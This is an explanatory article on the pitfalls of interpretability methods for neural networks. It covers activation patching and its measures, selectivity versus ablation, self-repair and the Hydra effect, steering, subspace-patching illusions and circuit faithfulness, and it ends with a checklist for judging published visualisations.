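Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for its key tokens. Earlier work using this method suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was much weaker when they instead swapped one subject for another. They suspect that noise partly disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, though they don't claim that the earlier result was an illusion.

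How a patch's effect is measured also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer the difference between two tokens' scores, but this can mislead too. In the corrupted run, "Rome" has a much higher score than "Paris", so a patch that merely damages the model may lower that score and appear to help "Paris". Checking each score separately would reveal this.

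Both the method and the measure remain in use. *For What Reason?* (2026) studies how language models represent causation and antithesis by patching activations and measuring the difference between the scores for "able" and "unable". *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score chatbot answers, offers noising, denoising and zero ablation. It warns that zero ablation in particular can produce activations outside the model's normal range.

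Patching every neuron in Llama-3-8B separately would take 458,752 runs for a single pair of prompts. A faster method called *attribution patching* estimates each effect as

(clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient.

This needs only a few runs in total, but it relies on a gradient, so it can miss a large effect when the output has levelled off.

### Bright, selective units that hardly matter

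A unit that lights up for only one kind of input stands out on a display. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such units are especially important in image classifiers. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit averaging 4 on pictures of dogs and 1 on everything else would have a selectivity of 0.6. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network became.

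In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. Removing selective units was also no more harmful than removing unselective ones in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

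These results suggest that a display of the most selective units may not show the network's key parts. But removing units one at a time could underestimate their importance, because several selective units may do the same job, so that the network still works without any one of them. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), another group confirmed the result for single units, but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when they removed many units together.

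*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) raises another problem with ablation. The network was trained with the unit present, so removing the unit afterwards can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. To study this, researchers added a term to the training objective to encourage or discourage selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity seems important early in training. A unit could therefore help a network learn but be unnecessary afterwards.

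Similarly, neuron 2123 in the language model GPT-2 Small indicates a state without controlling it. A display could show each unit's brightness separately from the effect of removing it, and also show the effect of removing groups of similar units.

### Later layers that compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing a layer often does less damage than losing its direct contribution alone would, even though later layers also lose whatever information it gave them. They tested a 7-billion-weight language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one layer at a time with outputs from other prompts.

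In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. The researchers named this the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that regrew its heads. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most probable token, also lowered it less after the removal. For the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that had contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

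An activation display can't reveal a backup that starts working only after another part fails. It may show layer 20 as unimportant even though that layer would compensate if layer 18 were removed. An ablation score can also mislead, because layer 20's compensation can make layer 18 look unimportant even though layer 18 contributed heavily in the normal run. Showing both each layer's direct contribution and the effect of removing it would help, since a large gap between them suggests compensation.

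*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for the same effect when single attention heads were removed. It defines *self-repair* as the part of a head's lost contribution that is offset by changes elsewhere in the model. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of many models, on ordinary text as well as specially written prompts. But it varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

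Some of this repair comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. Removing a head often shortens the stream vector, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the vector shrank 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers.

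They also traced part of the repair to individual MLP neurons that partly erase a head's contribution in normal runs. When the head is missing, these neurons have less to erase. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. For one head, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a single example is weak evidence that a neuron is the head's "backup".

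A network's self-repair after a component is removed is usually incomplete, so removal can still reveal the most important components. Borderline components are the most likely to be missed, since they may seem irrelevant when the network compensates for them particularly well.

### Layers that correct each other

Compensation after damage may be related to the way layers partly cancel each other's output in normal runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, adjacent layers tended to add partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the second layer cancels about 20% of what the first one added.

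That is much more than chance would produce, since two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero. The pattern was absent early in training and appeared later. To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, the researchers doubled the first layer's contribution, and the second layer opposed it more strongly.

The correction reversed some parts of the earlier contribution and reinforced others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones, but they haven't tested this explanation. They didn't find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, which is another reason not to assume that a finding about GPT-2 applies to newer models.

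A feature that looks bright in one layer of the display may be a temporary signal that the next layer cancels. Following that feature's direction through several layers would show whether the signal lasts.

### Steering a decision with a few neurons

*Steering* changes activations to push the output toward a chosen result, for example by amplifying a feature for "Texas". It shows that changing those activations can control the output, but not that the model normally uses them that way.

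Patrawala and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective steering required raising a feature to as much as ten times its highest observed activation. They suggest that the model may correct for smaller changes. The model's response at such high activations is weak evidence about what the feature does at normal levels.

Changing a small set of neurons can also change a model's answer. In a recent informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, changing 100 of its 239,616 MLP neurons switched the predicted state capital. The change raised the new answer's score by about 11 points, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. The experiment used the 100 neurons with the largest estimated effects, calculated from the gradient and the difference in each neuron's activation between two prompts.

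The comparison with random neurons shows that the ranking worked, but it is an easy test to pass. Sorting 240,000 neurons by their estimated effect will probably turn up some with large effects, even in a network without meaningful organisation. Choosing the neurons on one set of prompts and testing them on another would be more informative.

When a network answers two prompts differently, the neurons responsible may not be the brightest ones in the display. A neuron whose activation is 50 on both prompts can't explain the difference, but one that changes from 0 to 2 might. Displaying the differences in activation between the two prompts would therefore help more than displaying the activations for either prompt alone.

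### Patches that create their own effect

Patching one direction within a component can produce an effect that patching the whole component doesn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. It can happen with just two units:

- Unit X is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but its output weight is zero.
- Unit Y has an output weight of 1, but its activation is zero on both prompts.

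Neither unit affects the choice between "Paris" and "Rome". Suppose a researcher patches the sum X + Y to its value in the Eiffel Tower run and leaves the difference X − Y unchanged. In the Colosseum run, the activations are (−1, 0), so the sum and the difference are both −1. The sum in the Eiffel Tower run is 1, so the patch must set the activations to (0, 1).

Unit Y is now active, and the output rises from 0 to 1. The patch uses the information in X to activate a pathway that was dormant in both runs. Copying both units completely would give (1, 0) and leave the output at 0, so comparing this patch with a patch of the whole component can reveal the problem.

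In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it would also reject some explanations that seem reasonable. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way the original experiments trained and evaluated the patches. Even so, the two-unit example shows that a successful patch doesn't prove the model normally uses that pathway.

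### Different circuits that pass the same test

Researchers often score a proposed circuit by how much of the original behaviour remains when they ablate the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that small changes in the ablation method or the measure of success can change these scores considerably, so it's risky to compare scores from studies that tested their circuits differently.

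A circuit can also score 100% with important parts missing. Suppose three heads contribute 6, 4 and −4 to the difference between two answers, for a total of 6. A circuit containing only the first head would score 100%, although it leaves out two heads with large effects. Adding the second head would raise the score to 167%. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such negative components as an unsolved problem. Comparing the model's whole output distribution before and after the ablation penalises deviations in either direction, but it also measures changes unrelated to the task.

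Even without negative components, there may be no single correct circuit. If a network answers "yes" whenever unit A or unit B is active, and both are active on every test prompt, a circuit with only A passes the test and so does one with only B. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues found that in small networks that compute logical functions, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations.

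More varied prompts can rule out some alternatives. A prompt that activates only B would show that the circuit with only A is incomplete. Adversarial ablation is also a stricter test than fixing everything outside the circuit at its average. But if two circuits still pass every test, the evidence supports only what they have in common.

### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording asked whether methods like these would work on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, while it ran three video games.

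In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", researchers removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip running video games and found some that were essential for only one of the games. A transistor performs a basic electrical operation, and one game's program may depend on it in a way that the others don't, but someone who didn't know how the chip worked might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". The researchers also found transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the picture, although their function wasn't to control brightness. The analyses revealed patterns in the data but did not show how the chip processes information.

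Researchers have at least as much access to a neural network as to the simulated chip. McGrath and colleagues point out that they know every connection, can read all the activations and can run long series of interventions quickly. Complete access didn't prevent wrong conclusions about the chip, so it won't prevent them about networks either. Recording more activations, or removing more units one at a time, may only produce a longer list of units that seem dedicated to one task but aren't, like the chip's "Donkey Kong" transistors.

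The analogy is weaker when researchers use a proposed explanation of the computation to predict the result of a specific change, because the experiment then tests that explanation, while removing a transistor only tests whether a game still runs. Researchers did this when they swapped "Texas" for "California" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, and when they replaced activations in the network that does clock arithmetic with values from formulas.

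Jonas and Kording could recognise a misleading result because the chip's designers knew which parts formed its registers and which did its arithmetic. Nobody has a designer's diagram for a large language model, but interpretability researchers can make a similar check by trying their methods on small networks whose mechanisms they already know.

### A checklist for published visualisations

- What does "in use" mean? If the claim is that the model relied on the displayed units, the researchers should say which output changed when they removed them.
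- What is the baseline? The same method should give a clearly different result for shuffled text, an untrained network or randomly chosen units, depending on the claim.
- Did the researchers use new prompts for the test? If they chose and labelled the units using the prompts in the picture, the match may be a coincidence. They should also say how many other prompts they tried.
- Which intervention did they use? The description should include what replaced the original activations and whether the researchers tested groups as well as single units. The result is stronger if it holds for more than one kind of replacement.
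- How much remains unexplained? The picture should come with an estimate of what it omits, such as reconstruction error, missing attention effects or pruned connections, and of how much the model's predictions get worse without it.
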